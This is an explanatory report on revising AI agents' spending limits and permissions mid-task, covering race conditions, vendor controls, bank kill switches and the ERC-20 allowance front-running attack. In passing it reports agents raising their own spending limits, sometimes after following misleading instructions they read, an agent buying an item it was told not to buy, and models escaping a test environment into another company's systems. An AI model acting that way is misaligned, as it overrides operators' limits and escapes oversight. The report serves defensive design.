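# Changing the permissions and spending limits of AI agents while they act

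## What does it take to change an agent's limits safely while it acts?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling online services, editing files, sending messages or buying things, and ordinary software carries them out. The agent acts on authority lent by a person or organisation, usually only for certain kinds of action and up to a set amount. The lender may want to reduce, extend or revoke that authority, often while the agent is working. The change takes time to reach the software that enforces it, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

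Suppose a small company lets a purchasing agent spend $100 on office supplies. The agent has already spent $30 and has just sent a $40 payment when the manager lowers the limit to $50. Whether the payment goes through, and how much the agent can spend afterward, depends on timing and on how the system records spending.

The company here is the *operator*, the person or organisation that gives an agent its authority and may change that authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the operator, who configures the agent and sets its policies, from the human user who asks for a task. In a small company, the manager may well be both. The *grant* is the recorded permission to act or spend, together with its conditions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses the word similarly, for the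 part of a user's authority that passes to an agent under stated conditions. The $100 is the grant's *limit*, the $30 is the *spent total*, and the $70 left is the *remaining allowance*. A *revision* is any change to the grant, whether it raises or lowers the limit, or replaces or withdraws the grant.

The *enforcement point* is the component that checks the grant and can refuse the action, in this case the company's payment service. Telling the agent about the new limit does not enforce it, because the model may have read "$100" at the start of its task, and a later message with a different number may not change what it does. An action *commits* when it takes lasting effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, defines this as the last point where the system can still withhold the effect. The $40 payment commits when the payment service sends an irrevocable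 order to the bank, even if the supplier receives the money two days later. Until it commits, the payment is an *in-flight action*.

### Races, atomic operations and the gap after a check

Either the payment or the revision may take effect first. If the payment commits first, the spent total rises to $70 and the limit then drops below what the agent has already spent. If the revision arrives first, the payment service adds $40 to $30 and refuses the payment because $70 exceeds the new $50 limit. Programmers call this a *race condition*, meaning that the result depends on timing and some of the possible results are bad. MITRE's *CWE-362*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a case where one piece of code needs a shared resource to itself for a while, but another can change the resource during that time.

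An operation is *atomic* when nothing else can read or change the record between its first step and its last. To handle a payment, the service reads the spent total, adds the new amount, compares the sum with the limit and writes the sum back. If these steps are not atomic and the agent has spent $30 of a $100 limit, the service can read that $30 for a $40 payment and again for a $50 payment before it writes back the first sum. Both payments pass, at $70 and $80, and the agent has spent $120 even though the limit was never revised.

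The record itself can also be wrong. In MITRE's worked example, an account holds 100 and two transfers, one of 80 and one of 1, both read that balance before either writes a new one. The transfer of 1 writes last and replaces the other's result, so the account shows 99 instead of 19. Another operation can interfere even with an instruction as short as "add one to x", because it consists of a read, an addition and a write.

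The *check-to-use gap* is the time between checking a permission and acting on it. Suppose the payment service approves the $40 payment at noon, puts it in a queue, and sends it to the bank five seconds later. A revision that arrives during those five seconds is too late for the check, so the payment commits under the old limit. This is usually called a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. MITRE's *CWE-367* suggests shortening the gap where nothing better is available, but adds that this does not fix the problem. The fix is to make the check and the commit one atomic operation, so that the service either sends the payment under the grant as it stands at that instant or does not send it.

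Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* was already wary in 1975 of speeding up a system by remembering the results of earlier permission checks, because someone must then update every remembered result whenever permissions change.

### Two tests of a safe revision

It helps to have a standard that a design can pass or fail. Two tests do most of the work:

1. Once the revision is in force, nothing outside the new grant commits.
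2. Total use never exceeds the larger of the old limit and the new one.

A revision is "in force" once every enforcement point applies it. The *revision window* is the time from the operator's decision until the revision is in force.

Neither test requires the agent to stay under $50 from the moment the manager decides to lower the limit, and no design could guarantee that. Until the revision arrives, the payment service has only the $100 grant to go by, so it treats a payment that commits one second before the revision arrives the same as one from last week. Faster messages shorten this delay. Grants that expire every minute unless the operator renews them also shorten it, and they work even when a message gets lost, but the agent can still use the old limit until the current grant expires. The service could ask the manager to confirm every payment, which would make her the enforcement point,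 but she could still change her mind a second after approving one.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, make this concession in their formal definition. When an operator retires some authority, each service that can produce effects sets up its own barrier. After its barrier, the service must not accept anything that relies on the retired authority. Anything it accepted before the barrier may still settle, even if the operator's central record had already marked the authority as retired. MITRE describes a hardware version of the same situation. A main memory controller sends each new range of permitted addresses to five helper units, but the updates travel among ordinary traffic, so a request that overtakes its update gets through under the old range.

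So the agent may spend $100 before the revision takes effect. This may annoy the manager, but the company did authorise that amount. Spending $120 would be different because no grant from the company allowed that much.

This can happen in systems that store only the remaining allowance. Suppose the $40 payment commits, leaving $30 of allowance, and the manager's revision then replaces that number with 50. The agent can now spend $50 more, for a total of $120. If it had used up its whole allowance just before the revision arrived, the total would be $150, the sum of the old limit and the new one. The best-documented case is the spending allowance in ERC-20, the common standard for tokens on the Ethereum blockchain. The operator's *exposure* is the largest total that any ordering of events can produce. It is $150 in this design, and a design that passes the second test would hold it to $100.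 One such design is *cumulative accounting*, which stores the limit and the total spent as separate numbers and compares them at each payment.

Both tests are needed because they catch different faults. A $40 payment that gets through the check-to-use gap brings the total to $70, which fails the first test but passes the second. With the overwritten allowance, each payment fits the record as it stood when the payment committed, so an auditor who checked the payments one at a time would miss the fault, which shows only in their sum.

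A revision that passes both tests can still cause problems. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a file owner who revokes a user's access while the user has the file open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt the work. Similarly, the purchasing agent can have its ink order refused after it has already paid for the printer. The tests determine which actions must not commit, but not how an operator should deal with half-finished work.

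### What "set it to $50" means

The manager's instruction could mean $50 in total, which leaves the agent $20, or $50 more, which lets its total spending reach $80. The two limits differ by the amount the agent has already spent, here $30, so they are the same before it spends anything and the difference grows as it spends.

If a revision adds to what the agent has already spent, the total it allows depends on when it arrives. A manager who sees $30 spent on her screen and types "50 more" intends a total of $80. If a $40 payment commits before her revision arrives, she has allowed $120.

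The second reading also makes the second test meaningless. If the new limit is "whatever the agent has spent when this arrives, plus $50", spending during the revision window can never push the total over the limit, because each dollar spent also raises the limit by a dollar. The test only works with a fixed limit, so "limit" here always means a total over the life of the grant. An operator who wants the agent to have $50 more can still read the spent total, $30 in this case, and set the limit to $80. If the $40 payment then commits first, the agent has $10 left instead of $50, and the limit is still $80.

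The same confusion can cause an error when an operator raises a limit. Suppose an agent has spent $20 of its $50 limit, and the operator wants to raise the total to $100. If the system stores the remaining allowance and the operator sets it to $100, the agent can spend $120 in total.

### Money runs down and permissions do not

The limits so far have been amounts of money, but limits on calls to a service work the same way, as do limits on tokens, the units of text that language-model providers charge for. All of these are *consumable* limits, meaning that each use reduces the amount left. *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, by Bowers, Bauer and colleagues, gives the example of a credential that opens a door once.

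Other grants are sets of rights that an agent can exercise repeatedly without using them up. A *scope*, for instance, is a named set of operations that an access token permits, such as reading a calendar or issuing refunds.

An agent normally needs both permission to act and a budget. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, explicitly separates the two. A budget limits how much permissible work may run, but does not authorise any of it. For example, an agent with a $70 allowance and permission to buy stationery still may not buy a laptop.

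An enforcement point can check a right just by reading the grant, so many services can each keep a copy, but a copy may be out of date. To check a consumable limit, it must both read and update the total spent. If two services keep separate totals, the agent can spend the limit twice.

The first test is the main one for narrowing a set of rights. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an operation that lets a running agent continue with a strict subset of its earlier rights, and requires the change to reach every part of the system that consults those rights. The second test does not apply as it stands, because there is no running total to overshoot, but a similar one does. Suppose the old grant lets an agent read customer files, and the new one removes that right but lets the agent email outsiders. If the mail service receives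 the change before the file store, the agent can for a while read a customer file and email it out, which neither grant allowed. Updating the file store first prevents that overlap, but it does not remove files the agent read earlier and still has in its working memory. As Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking access to a data source can block future reads, but information the workflow has already stored needs its own controls.

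A late cut does more harm than a late raise, because the agent can usually retry a payment that was wrongly refused but can't take back money it has already spent. So when a revision contains both, it makes sense to apply the cut first. Raises can still do damage if messages arrive out of order. For example, a manager might type $200 by mistake and correct it to $50 a moment later, but the payment service receives the correction first. Unless revisions carry a number or some other mark of their order, the service will then replace the correct limit with the mistaken one.

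### Why agents make this common

The same races were possible when companies lowered the limits on employees' cards, long before there were AI agents, but they rarely mattered much. A human buyer makes a few purchases a day, and the manager can phone and ask them to hold off. An agent may send many requests a minute, at any hour, so there may be no pause between requests in which to make a change.

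An agent can send several requests at once, and each may pass a check against the same remaining allowance. To prevent this, the check can set the amount aside for one particular action, which is called a *reservation*. Zhou and Zhang stress that checking what is left and reserving it must be one indivisible step, since otherwise two buyers can both reserve the last item. Retries make spending even harder to count, because a payment request that times out may still have gone through. An agent that gets no answer may split the order in two or go to another shop, and the payment service then has no easy way to recognise the new requests as a second attempt at the same purchase.

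Limits can also fail when agents hand work to other agents. In a simple example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two helpers, each of which may buy one item. Both helpers keep to their limits, but together they buy two items. *Concordat* (2026), a system for structuring the work of language-model agents, prevents this by splitting the budget. It deducts each helper's allowance from the delegating agent's, so two agents can't spend the same money.

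Splitting the allowance prevents double spending but makes the limit harder to lower. Suppose the purchasing agent, having spent $30, gives its two helpers $35 each instead of making the $40 payment itself. Its own remaining allowance is now zero. If the manager then lowers the limit to $50 but changes only the purchasing agent's record, the helpers can still spend their $70, bringing the total to $100. Shutting down the purchasing agent doesn't help either, because long-running agents, as Zhu and Wang observe, leave behind queued jobs, scheduled tasks and credentials held by others, all of which can keep working after the agent that created them has stopped.

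## How do operators change what an agent may spend or do?

In most products available in late 2026, the operator changes a limit on the provider's servers, and the agent encounters the change when the provider refuses a payment. Some providers let the operator edit the limit directly, while others require the operator to remove the old rule first or issue the agent a new key. The method affects whether earlier spending counts against the new limit. Most providers say little about what happens to actions already under way.

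### Editing a number

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers connect an AI agent to their account so that it can trade for them. When Coinbase launched this feature in June 2026, it promised that customers would "soon" be able to set exact limits. It added these limits on 11 November, under the name Coinbase Agent Controls.

A Coinbase customer can cap the value of a single order and the combined value of all orders in the last 24 hours. According to The Paypers, a trade publication on payments, only the account holder can change these settings, after signing in with a password and a second factor. Coinbase checks every new or edited order on its own servers. It refuses any order that would exceed a cap and tells the agent how much of the cap is left.

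The purchasing agent's $100 limit covered the whole life of its grant. Under a 24-hour cap, each order stops counting once it is a day old, so the two tests apply to any 24-hour period. Suppose an agent has traded $600 in the past 24 hours under a $1,000 cap, and the customer lowers the cap to $500. Under Coinbase's definition, the company should refuse new orders until enough of that $600 is more than a day old. The agent could then trade at most $1,000 in any 24 hours, so the edit would pass the second test if Coinbase makes each check atomic.

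Coinbase doesn't say whether lowering a cap affects orders that are already waiting. An agent can place an order to buy only if the price falls to a certain level, and that order may stay open for some time. Coinbase checks new and edited orders against the cap, which suggests that a lower cap doesn't affect a waiting order. The customer can still cancel the order, because a cap never blocks a cancellation. In its guide for agents, Coinbase warns that a successful reply from the server does not prove that a cancellation worked, so someone has to look up the result for each order. Lowering the cap before cancelling makes sense because it gives the agent less room to replace the cancelled orders.

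Kraken, another exchange, has a cruder way to clear open orders. A program starts a countdown and must keep renewing it. If the countdown runs out, Kraken cancels all of that client's open orders. This helps when an agent crashes or loses its connection, but much less when the agent is still running and can renew the countdown itself.

Coinbase's caps also have gaps. The company values an order when the agent submits it, before fees, so an order to buy at whatever price is available can cost more than the cap. The caps don't apply to closing a position or to moving money between the customer's own portfolios. The first exemption is useful when a customer cuts an agent off, because the agent can still sell what it holds. But Coinbase also says that a cap of 0 pauses all agent orders, and it doesn't explain whether that includes orders that close a position.

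A third control, auto-stop, takes effect automatically. The customer chooses a percentage loss, and if the portfolio falls further than that, the agent stops placing trades until the customer turns trading back on in the app. This description comes from Coinbase's announcement, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). Coinbase's developer documentation covers the two caps but not auto-stop, so it is unclear whether auto-stop cancels pending orders. Anything the agent has already bought can keep losing value after the stop. A fourth control, which would let customers choose the kinds of product an agent may trade, had not launched when Coinbase announced the other three.

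Limits on computing work can be simpler still. Notion, a maker of workplace software, lets a program set the number of credits that one of a customer's custom agents may use. The program sends a whole number to set the limit or an empty value to clear it. It cannot make the change conditional on the current limit. So if one administrator cuts the limit from 500 to 100, and a colleague who last saw 500 then sets it to 600, the cut is lost. *Compare-and-set*, an update that takes effect only if the stored value is still the one the sender expected, would reject the colleague's edit. Notion does return the time of the last edit, which may help the administrators work out afterward what happened. Notion does not say whether credits already used count toward a new limit, or what happens to an agent that is halfway through a task.

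Entering zero or leaving a setting blank has different effects in different products, so operators are better off learning the differences before an emergency. At Coinbase, a cap of 0 pauses the agent's orders, but with no cap they are unlimited. At Notion, clearing the limit also removes it. At Kraken, sending 0 switches off the countdown.

### Removing a rule and setting a new one

Circle, which issues the dollar-based token USDC, offers wallets that agents can use to hold and spend money. The owner sets spending caps per transaction, day, week and month, and confirms a new rule with a one-time code. Circle rejects requests that exceed a cap. It says that the agent never sees the key shares that move the funds.

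According to Circle, an owner who wants to change a wallet's spending limit must reset the old limit before setting a new one, because the command that sets a limit fails if one already exists. A wallet with no custom limit gets a default of 100 USDC a month. If the old custom limit was lower than the default, the agent can therefore spend more than that limit allowed until the owner sets the new one.

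Suppose an agent has spent 30 of a monthly limit of 50 USDC, and the owner wants to lower the limit to 40. After the reset, the default limit of 100 applies until the owner sets the new one. If Circle counts the 30 already spent, the agent can spend another 70, for a total of 100. That fails the second test because the total exceeds 50, the larger of the old and new limits. If the reset also clears the count, the total could reach 130. The gap may last only seconds, but that can be long enough for an agent to overspend. This example follows from Circle's description of the commands and is not a reported loss.

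*How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC*, a 2026 guide from the trade site Stablecoin Insider, warns owners for the same reason not to reset limits during an incident. It recommends tightening the existing limit directly, but Circle's instructions do not allow this when a limit of the same kind already exists.

An owner may be able to avoid this. Circle allows one limit across all supported blockchains and a separate limit for each blockchain, and the stricter one applies. An owner who has only the general limit could leave it in place and add a lower one for the blockchain where the agent spends money, so the wallet would never fall back to the default. The owner would have to do this for every blockchain the agent uses, and could do it only once on each, because lowering the limit again would require a reset.

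In Circle's system, lowering an agent's spending caps does not cancel approvals the agent has already given other programs to draw USDC from the wallet. Circle counts the full amount of an approval when the agent submits it, but it does not check the later withdrawals, so the other program can still draw the money.

Many agents pay for data and online services through x402, a protocol in which the agent signs a payment and another service then checks and settles it. Stablecoin Insider warns that logging the agent out does not undo the signature, so the payment may still settle. Logging out also clears the stored credentials on only one machine. Circle has a separate command for cancelling pending transfers, but no single control that stops everything.

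Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has announced a service that lets the owner of a main wallet fund separate wallets for agents and set each one's spending cap and approved merchants. In August 2026, customers could only reserve wallet names, and the service was due in the following months, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls*. The announcement did not cover lowering a cap while an agent was spending.

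A separately funded wallet limits an agent's spending even without a cap, because the agent can't spend more than the owner put in. Coinbase similarly advises customers to create a separate portfolio and fund it only with what they are willing to risk. If the owner withdraws money while the agent is paying for something, there may be too little left for one of them, but together they can't take out more than the balance. This holds only if the owner withdraws a specific amount, because a command that topped the wallet back up to a chosen balance would recreate the problem with an overwritten allowance.

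### Revoking a key

An operator can also stop an agent from making requests by taking away its API key, a secret string that identifies the agent's requests. Meow, which offers business accounts that agents can operate, gives each agent its own key. Some keys only let an agent read the account. Others let it prepare payments for a person to approve, or make payments by itself within set limits.

Of these companies, Meow explains most clearly what happens to in-flight payments, in *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to Your Business Account Instantly*, an undated page on its own product. The account holder can revoke one agent's key from the dashboard, and the key stops working at once. Payments the agent prepared but nobody approved stay in the queue, where the account holder can approve or discard them. Payments the agent already submitted may still complete, "depending on timing".

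That last case fails the first test if Meow could still have stopped the payment when the account holder revoked the key. Meow doesn't say whether it could.

Revoking a key is permanent, so an account holder who only wants to pause an agent must issue a new key later. Meow suggests preparing keys with different permission levels in advance. It does not say whether spending under the old key counts against the limits on the new one. If the count restarts at zero, the agent could spend up to the old and new limits combined, as can happen with an overwritten allowance.

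A Coinbase customer cuts off an agent by revoking its connection in the account's security settings. Coinbase warns that deleting the agent's local instructions or clearing its chat history does not revoke anything. The company's Spend Permissions, which store a grant in a blockchain contract, have to be revoked separately.

### Signed payment mandates

A *payment mandate* is a signed record of what a user allows an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) creates these records so that the companies involved in a disputed purchase can see the limits the user approved.

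Editing a signed mandate invalidates its signature, so to lower a limit, the user has to sign a new mandate and make sure that everyone who might accept the old one refuses it. A retailer that checks only the signature and the amount can't detect the change. It would need to look up the mandate's current status before each sale, or accept only mandates that expire quickly.

Luitel (2026) explains in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that AP2 does not settle who bears the loss from a disputed purchase. He doesn't cover changing or withdrawing a mandate, but he describes a closely related failure in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway, and the retailer accepts the order because the agent still has a valid access token from an approval weeks earlier. Luitel proposes that the retailer check the task's signed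 limits at checkout.

US law gives users a reason to tell the payment company about a revision, as well as the agent. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client alert from the US law firm Goodwin, explains that a user who gives an agent credentials is generally responsible for what follows, unless the financial institution breached its own security procedures or had received notice that the user revoked the agent's authority. The alert advises payment platforms to let users narrow or withdraw an agent's authority easily and to apply the change before the next transaction executes, which is close to the first test. A platform that followed this advice strictly would have to recheck queued payments as well as new ones.

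### Keeping the power to revise from the agent

If an agent can choose its own new limit, the second test does not protect the operator, who could lose all the money the agent can reach. Even an agent that isn't malicious may raise its limit, because it treats the limit as an obstacle to finishing its task or follows misleading instructions in something it reads. *I-HITL*, by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale (2026), found that AI agents often raised their own wallet spending limits.

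*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an ordinary cryptocurrency wallet suits agents badly, because anyone who holds its private key controls everything in it. It recommends giving agents delegated authority instead, and enforcing hard limits such as spending caps as close to the wallet as possible. Coinbase takes this approach with a separate wallet for agents. It says only the customer can add funds or set the maximum for each call and each session. The restriction on adding funds matters because new funds can increase what an agent can spend even if its cap stays the same.

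Most of the danger comes from raising limits, so a system can treat raises and cuts differently. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for payments by agents, requires the owner to confirm any budget increase biometrically, such as with a fingerprint, and includes an emergency freeze. Coinbase lets an agent attach a maximum price to an x402 payment, but this can only lower Coinbase's ceiling of 5 USDC per payment. Cloudflare plans to let agents request more money when they reach a limit, but a person would decide whether to grant it, so an agent couldn't approve its own request.

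So the operator must deny the agent access to the settings page and to anything that can authorise a revision, such as an administrator's login or a token that can change limits.

### What banks are doing

A customer who gives an agent their bank login removes this separation. The agent can then do whatever the customer can do online, and the bank may have no separate permissions for the agent that it could narrow. In October 2026, Reuters reported that large US banks were restricting outside agents in customer accounts (relayed in Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*). Banks find these agents hard to distinguish from their customers, and may not be able to treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer shared the login. Morgan Stanley has blocked such agents from its platforms entirely, although a person familiar with the matter said the bank had not found any acting without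 authority.

Banks are also tightening limits on their own agents. A November Reuters report, apparently republished as Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, attributes this to experimental OpenAI models that escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to unnamed sources, banks are restricting which systems their agents can reach and how long they can work, and are keeping passwords and activity records away from them. A time limit is valuable because it stops the agent even if nobody notices a problem.

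Several banks are reviewing "kill switches", controls that shut an agent down. Another account of the Reuters report, The News' *US banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents*, adds that these would disconnect the agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. Identifying those processes addresses the leftover jobs that Zhu and Wang warn about. Shutting an agent down can interrupt work the bank depends on, so banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. Neither account covers what happens to an agent's unfinished payments when someone uses the switch.

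The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that supervisors were asking banks about kill switches and who had authority to intervene. It is hard to tell how many banks are ready. Wolters Kluwer, a business information company, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared, and 34% chose kill switches. American Banker added the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators to get its headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. But a bank that is least prepared on kill switches may still have one, so the survey doesn't support the headline.

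### How the systems compare

"Unstated" below means that the provider's documentation or announcement does not cover the point or, for AP2, that Luitel's account does not.

| System and status | Who may revise | Where the limit applies | What a revision does | Actions already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase Agent Controls: caps and auto-stop live since November 2026 | Signed-in account holder | Coinbase's servers | Changes the cap | Agent may cancel orders; effect of a lower cap or auto-stop on waiting orders unstated |
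| Circle agent wallets: available | Wallet owner, with a one-time code | Circle, for requests sent through it | Removes the old limit, then sets a new one; whether earlier spending counts is unstated | Existing token approvals survive; effect on pending payments unstated |
| Cloudflare Wallets: announced August 2026, with only name reservations open then | Owner of the main wallet | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
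| Meow business accounts: on offer | Account holder | Meow's platform | Ends the old key for good; whether spending carries over to a new key is unstated | Submitted payments may complete; unapproved payments stay in the queue |
| Notion credit limits: available | Holder of an authorised API token | Unstated | Overwrites or clears the limit; whether earlier use counts is unstated | Unstated |
| Google's AP2: a protocol that other companies can build on | User approves the original limits; later changes unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

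## How can changing a token allowance let a spender exceed both the old and the new limit?

The approvals that stay in force after someone lowers a spending cap in Circle's wallets are token allowances. A token such as USDC exists on Ethereum as a *token contract*, a program stored on the blockchain that records how many tokens each account holds. To move tokens, someone sends the contract a signed request, called a *transaction*. New transactions usually wait in a public pool until whoever assembles the next block puts them in order, and a sender can often get an earlier place by offering a higher fee. Anyone can read a waiting transaction and try to have another one processed before it, which programmers call *front-running*.

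*ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines two functions for spending someone else's tokens. The owner, who is the operator here, sets an allowance by calling `approve` with a spender's address and an amount. The spender can then call `transferFrom` repeatedly to move the owner's tokens to any address, until the allowance runs out. *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified version of the code. `transferFrom` checks that the allowance and the owner's balance both cover the payment, then subtracts the payment from each. `approve` just replaces the old allowance with the new amount.

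The contract stores only the remaining allowance, not the total spent. When the operator approves an allowance of 50, the spender can therefore take up to 50 more, however much it has already taken.

### From 100 to 50

Vladimirov and Khovratovich (2016), in *ERC20 API*, published the attack that follows from this. They traced it to the standard itself, which means that any contract that implements the standard faithfully may be vulnerable. CodeHawks' *Approval Race Condition Allows Front-Running Attack* (2025), a report from a code-auditing contest, includes a test that runs the attack on an owner with 200 tokens:

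| Event | Remaining allowance | Owner's balance | Total taken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The owner's approval of 100 takes effect | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| The owner sends an approval of 50, which waits in the pool | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| The spender sees it and gets a transfer of 100 in first | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| The approval of 50 takes effect | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| The spender transfers another 50 | 0 | 50 | 150 |

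If the approval of 50 had taken effect first, the contract would have rejected the transfer of 100, and the spender could have taken only 50. The test fixes the order of events, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how easily a real spender could transfer the 100 before the new approval takes effect.

A spender can exceed both limits even though each transfer and each approval is atomic. The operator chooses the new limit based on an allowance of 100, but the spender can use that allowance before the contract writes 50. Vladimirov and Khovratovich point out that an ordinary account can't prevent this, because it can't read the allowance and change it in a single operation. An owner that is itself a smart contract can do both at once.

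### How large the overrun can get

When an operator changes a spender's allowance from N tokens to M, the spender can take up to N before the change takes effect. The contract then sets the allowance to M regardless of how much the spender has already taken, so the spender can take up to M more. The spender can therefore take up to N + M tokens in total, provided the account holds that many.

The operator never meant to allow more than the larger of the two amounts. Since the spender can take up to N + M, the largest possible overrun is the smaller amount. In the cut from 100 to 50, it is 50. In another CodeHawks report (2025), a cut from 10 to 1 lets the spender take 11, an overrun of only 1. A cut to zero has no overrun, because the spender can take at most the old allowance.

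Raising an allowance has the same flaw, and the spender can exceed the limit by more. CodeHawks' *Race Condition in approve/transfer-from methods* describes an owner who raises an allowance from 100 to 200 and loses 300. A raise from 100 to 110 lets the spender take 210, almost twice what the owner intended.

If a spender uses up each allowance just before the next one replaces it, it can take the sum of all of them, so every further change adds the new allowance to the possible total. Suppose an operator lowers an allowance from 100 to 20 in four steps, through 80, 60 and 40. The spender could take 100 + 80 + 60 + 40 + 20, or 300. A single cut from 100 to 20 would have limited it to 120.

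All of this assumes that the operator means 50 in total, not 50 more. The contract receives the same call in both cases, and Vladimirov and Khovratovich complain that the standard doesn't specify what repeated calls to `approve` mean.

No repair to the contract could have saved the first 100 tokens, because the spender took them before the revision took effect. Rahimian, Eskandari and Clark (2019), in *Resolving the Multiple Withdrawal Attack on ERC20 Tokens*, therefore treat the transfer of the old allowance, N, as legitimate and require a repair to prevent only the further transfer of the new allowance, M. A better contract would save this operator only 50 of the 150 tokens.

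### Why setting the allowance to zero first is not enough

Vogelsteller and Buterin's standard now advises wallets and other client software to set an allowance to zero before setting it to a new amount. It also advises against enforcing this in the token contract, to preserve compatibility with older contracts.

In the example, the operator would approve 0, wait for that to take effect, and then approve 50. The spender can still take 100 before the change to 0 takes effect. If the operator then approves 50 without checking whether the spender took the 100, the spender can take the 50 too, for a total of 150 again.

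Vladimirov and Khovratovich call the two-step method "quite safe", but only if the owner makes sure that the spender took nothing before the allowance was set to zero. That is hard to do because the allowance is 0 afterward either way. If the operator's transaction is processed first, it changes the allowance from 100 to 0. If the spender's transfer is processed first, it uses up the 100, and the operator's transaction then replaces 0 with 0.

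The contract's public log helps only in some cases. The standard requires a contract to log an *event*, a short public record, for every transfer and approval. The approval event includes the new allowance but not the old one, so it shows zero in both cases. The transfer event includes the account the tokens left, the account that received them and the amount, but not who initiated the transfer.

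If the log contains no transfer out of the operator's account, she can be sure that the spender took nothing. If it contains one and she has approved only one spender, she knows who made it. But an operator with several agents may not be able to tell which of them moved the tokens. The recipient's address doesn't identify who moved them, as Rahimian and colleagues explain, because a spender can send the tokens to an accomplice, and another approved spender can send tokens to the suspect.

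She could find out by replaying the transactions on a full copy of the blockchain, but Rahimian and colleagues consider this too slow and heavy for an ordinary wallet app. Without that copy, the app would have to ask the operator to judge whether a transfer looked suspicious.

Some contracts log more than the standard requires. Many token developers reuse OpenZeppelin's contract code, which used to log an approval event whenever a spender drew on its allowance. An app could reconstruct every allowance from those events, so it could tell the two zeros apart. According to OpenZeppelin's *ERC-20* documentation, version 5 of the code no longer logs this event by default, which saves fees, but developers can turn it back on.

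Setting the allowance to zero first is still useful, because the spender can take nothing more once that change takes effect. The operator can then work out how much the spender has taken without the total changing while she checks. If she wants a total limit of 50 and the spender has already taken 40, she should approve 10. If it has taken 100, she should leave the allowance at zero. She should approve 50 only if the spender has taken nothing.

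### How serious the flaw is in practice

There is little evidence of thefts carried out this way. LancerShield's *Golem Network Token Approve Front-Running Exploit* describes several attacks on holders of a token called GNT, with an estimated total loss of about $400,000. But Rahimian and colleagues cite GNT as a token that avoids the race because its contract has no `approve` or `transferFrom` function. The attacks LancerShield describes therefore could not have happened, unless it confused GNT with another token.

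Thieves have taken far more through existing approvals than by exploiting changes to an allowance. *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022) divides thefts of approved tokens into those where the user approved a malicious or hijacked application and those where the application had a security flaw. In September 2020, for example, an application called UniCat persuaded users to approve their tokens and stole more than $140,000. Ruaro and colleagues estimate that attackers have stolen over $65 million since 2020 by exploiting one kind of flaw in approved applications.

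Old approvals are a danger too. Revoke.cash, which lists thefts that exploit approvals, reports that in July 2026 an attacker gained control of the contracts of BarnBridge, a financial service that had shut down in 2023, and took about $777,000 from users whose approvals were still in place. Those users would have been safer withdrawing their approvals, and setting an allowance to zero carries no N + M risk.

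OpenZeppelin's developers seem to have reached a similar view of the race. They added two functions that change an allowance by a given amount instead of overwriting it, then removed them in 2023. Antoine (2026), in *The Token Approval Attack Surface That Grows With Every Fix*, reports their reasons from the project's issue tracker: the functions were not part of the standard, phishers had used one of them to steal $24 million, and the original race was "not critical nor high in the wild". Antoine's account is second-hand, and he writes for a company that sells blockchain monitoring.

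One user objected to the removal in a thread on OpenZeppelin's forum, *increaseAllowance and decreaseAllowance ERC20*, because it left client software to deal with the problem, where mistakes are easy to make. The person who defended the decision said he didn't work for OpenZeppelin. In another thread, *Why increaseAllowance and decreaseAllowance are removed from v5.x?*, a developer who asked which version to use was told to read about the race and decide whether it was risky enough to matter.

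A third thread, *Explain the practical use of increaseAllowance and decreaseAllowance functions on ERC20*, suggests why the race may be rare. Exchange applications usually ask users to approve a very large number so they never have to approve again. One participant concluded that protection against front-running seemed "theoretical". A user who has approved a practically unlimited amount has already put the whole balance at risk, so the race adds no further risk. The spender is also often a contract with published code, which anyone can check for an attack.

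Judges in the auditing contests have also dismissed the problem, marking all three CodeHawks reports invalid with the reason "Known issue". That doesn't mean they thought it harmless, since a known flaw can still be dangerous. The two reports on the same token give different likelihoods of an attack, one medium and the other high.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only moderate evidence of safety, because both of the spender's transfers are within the allowance at the time and a victim may never notice anything wrong. Someone with a full copy of the blockchain could count the spenders who used up an old allowance just before the owner changed it and then used the new one. Rahimian and colleagues compare possible repairs but don't attempt such a count.

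A spender may not need to win a race for position in the next block. Many tokens accept a *permit*, a signed message that sets an allowance when someone submits it to the contract. OpenZeppelin warns that permits have the same ordering problem as `approve`. Antoine argues that they remove the race, because an application can submit the permit and spend the tokens in the same transaction. For revisions, OpenZeppelin seems right. If the operator sends the spender a permit for 50 to replace an allowance of 100, the spender can take the 100 first, then submit the permit and take another 50.

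### When the spender is an agent

The habits that make the race rare don't suit AI agents well. An operator who wants to limit an agent's spending can't approve an unlimited amount, and she may revise the limit often as the work changes. Vladimirov and Khovratovich suggest approving only people the owner trusts or contracts whose published code contains no such attack. Checking an agent's code is less useful, because what the agent buys and when depends on the language model's output as it works.

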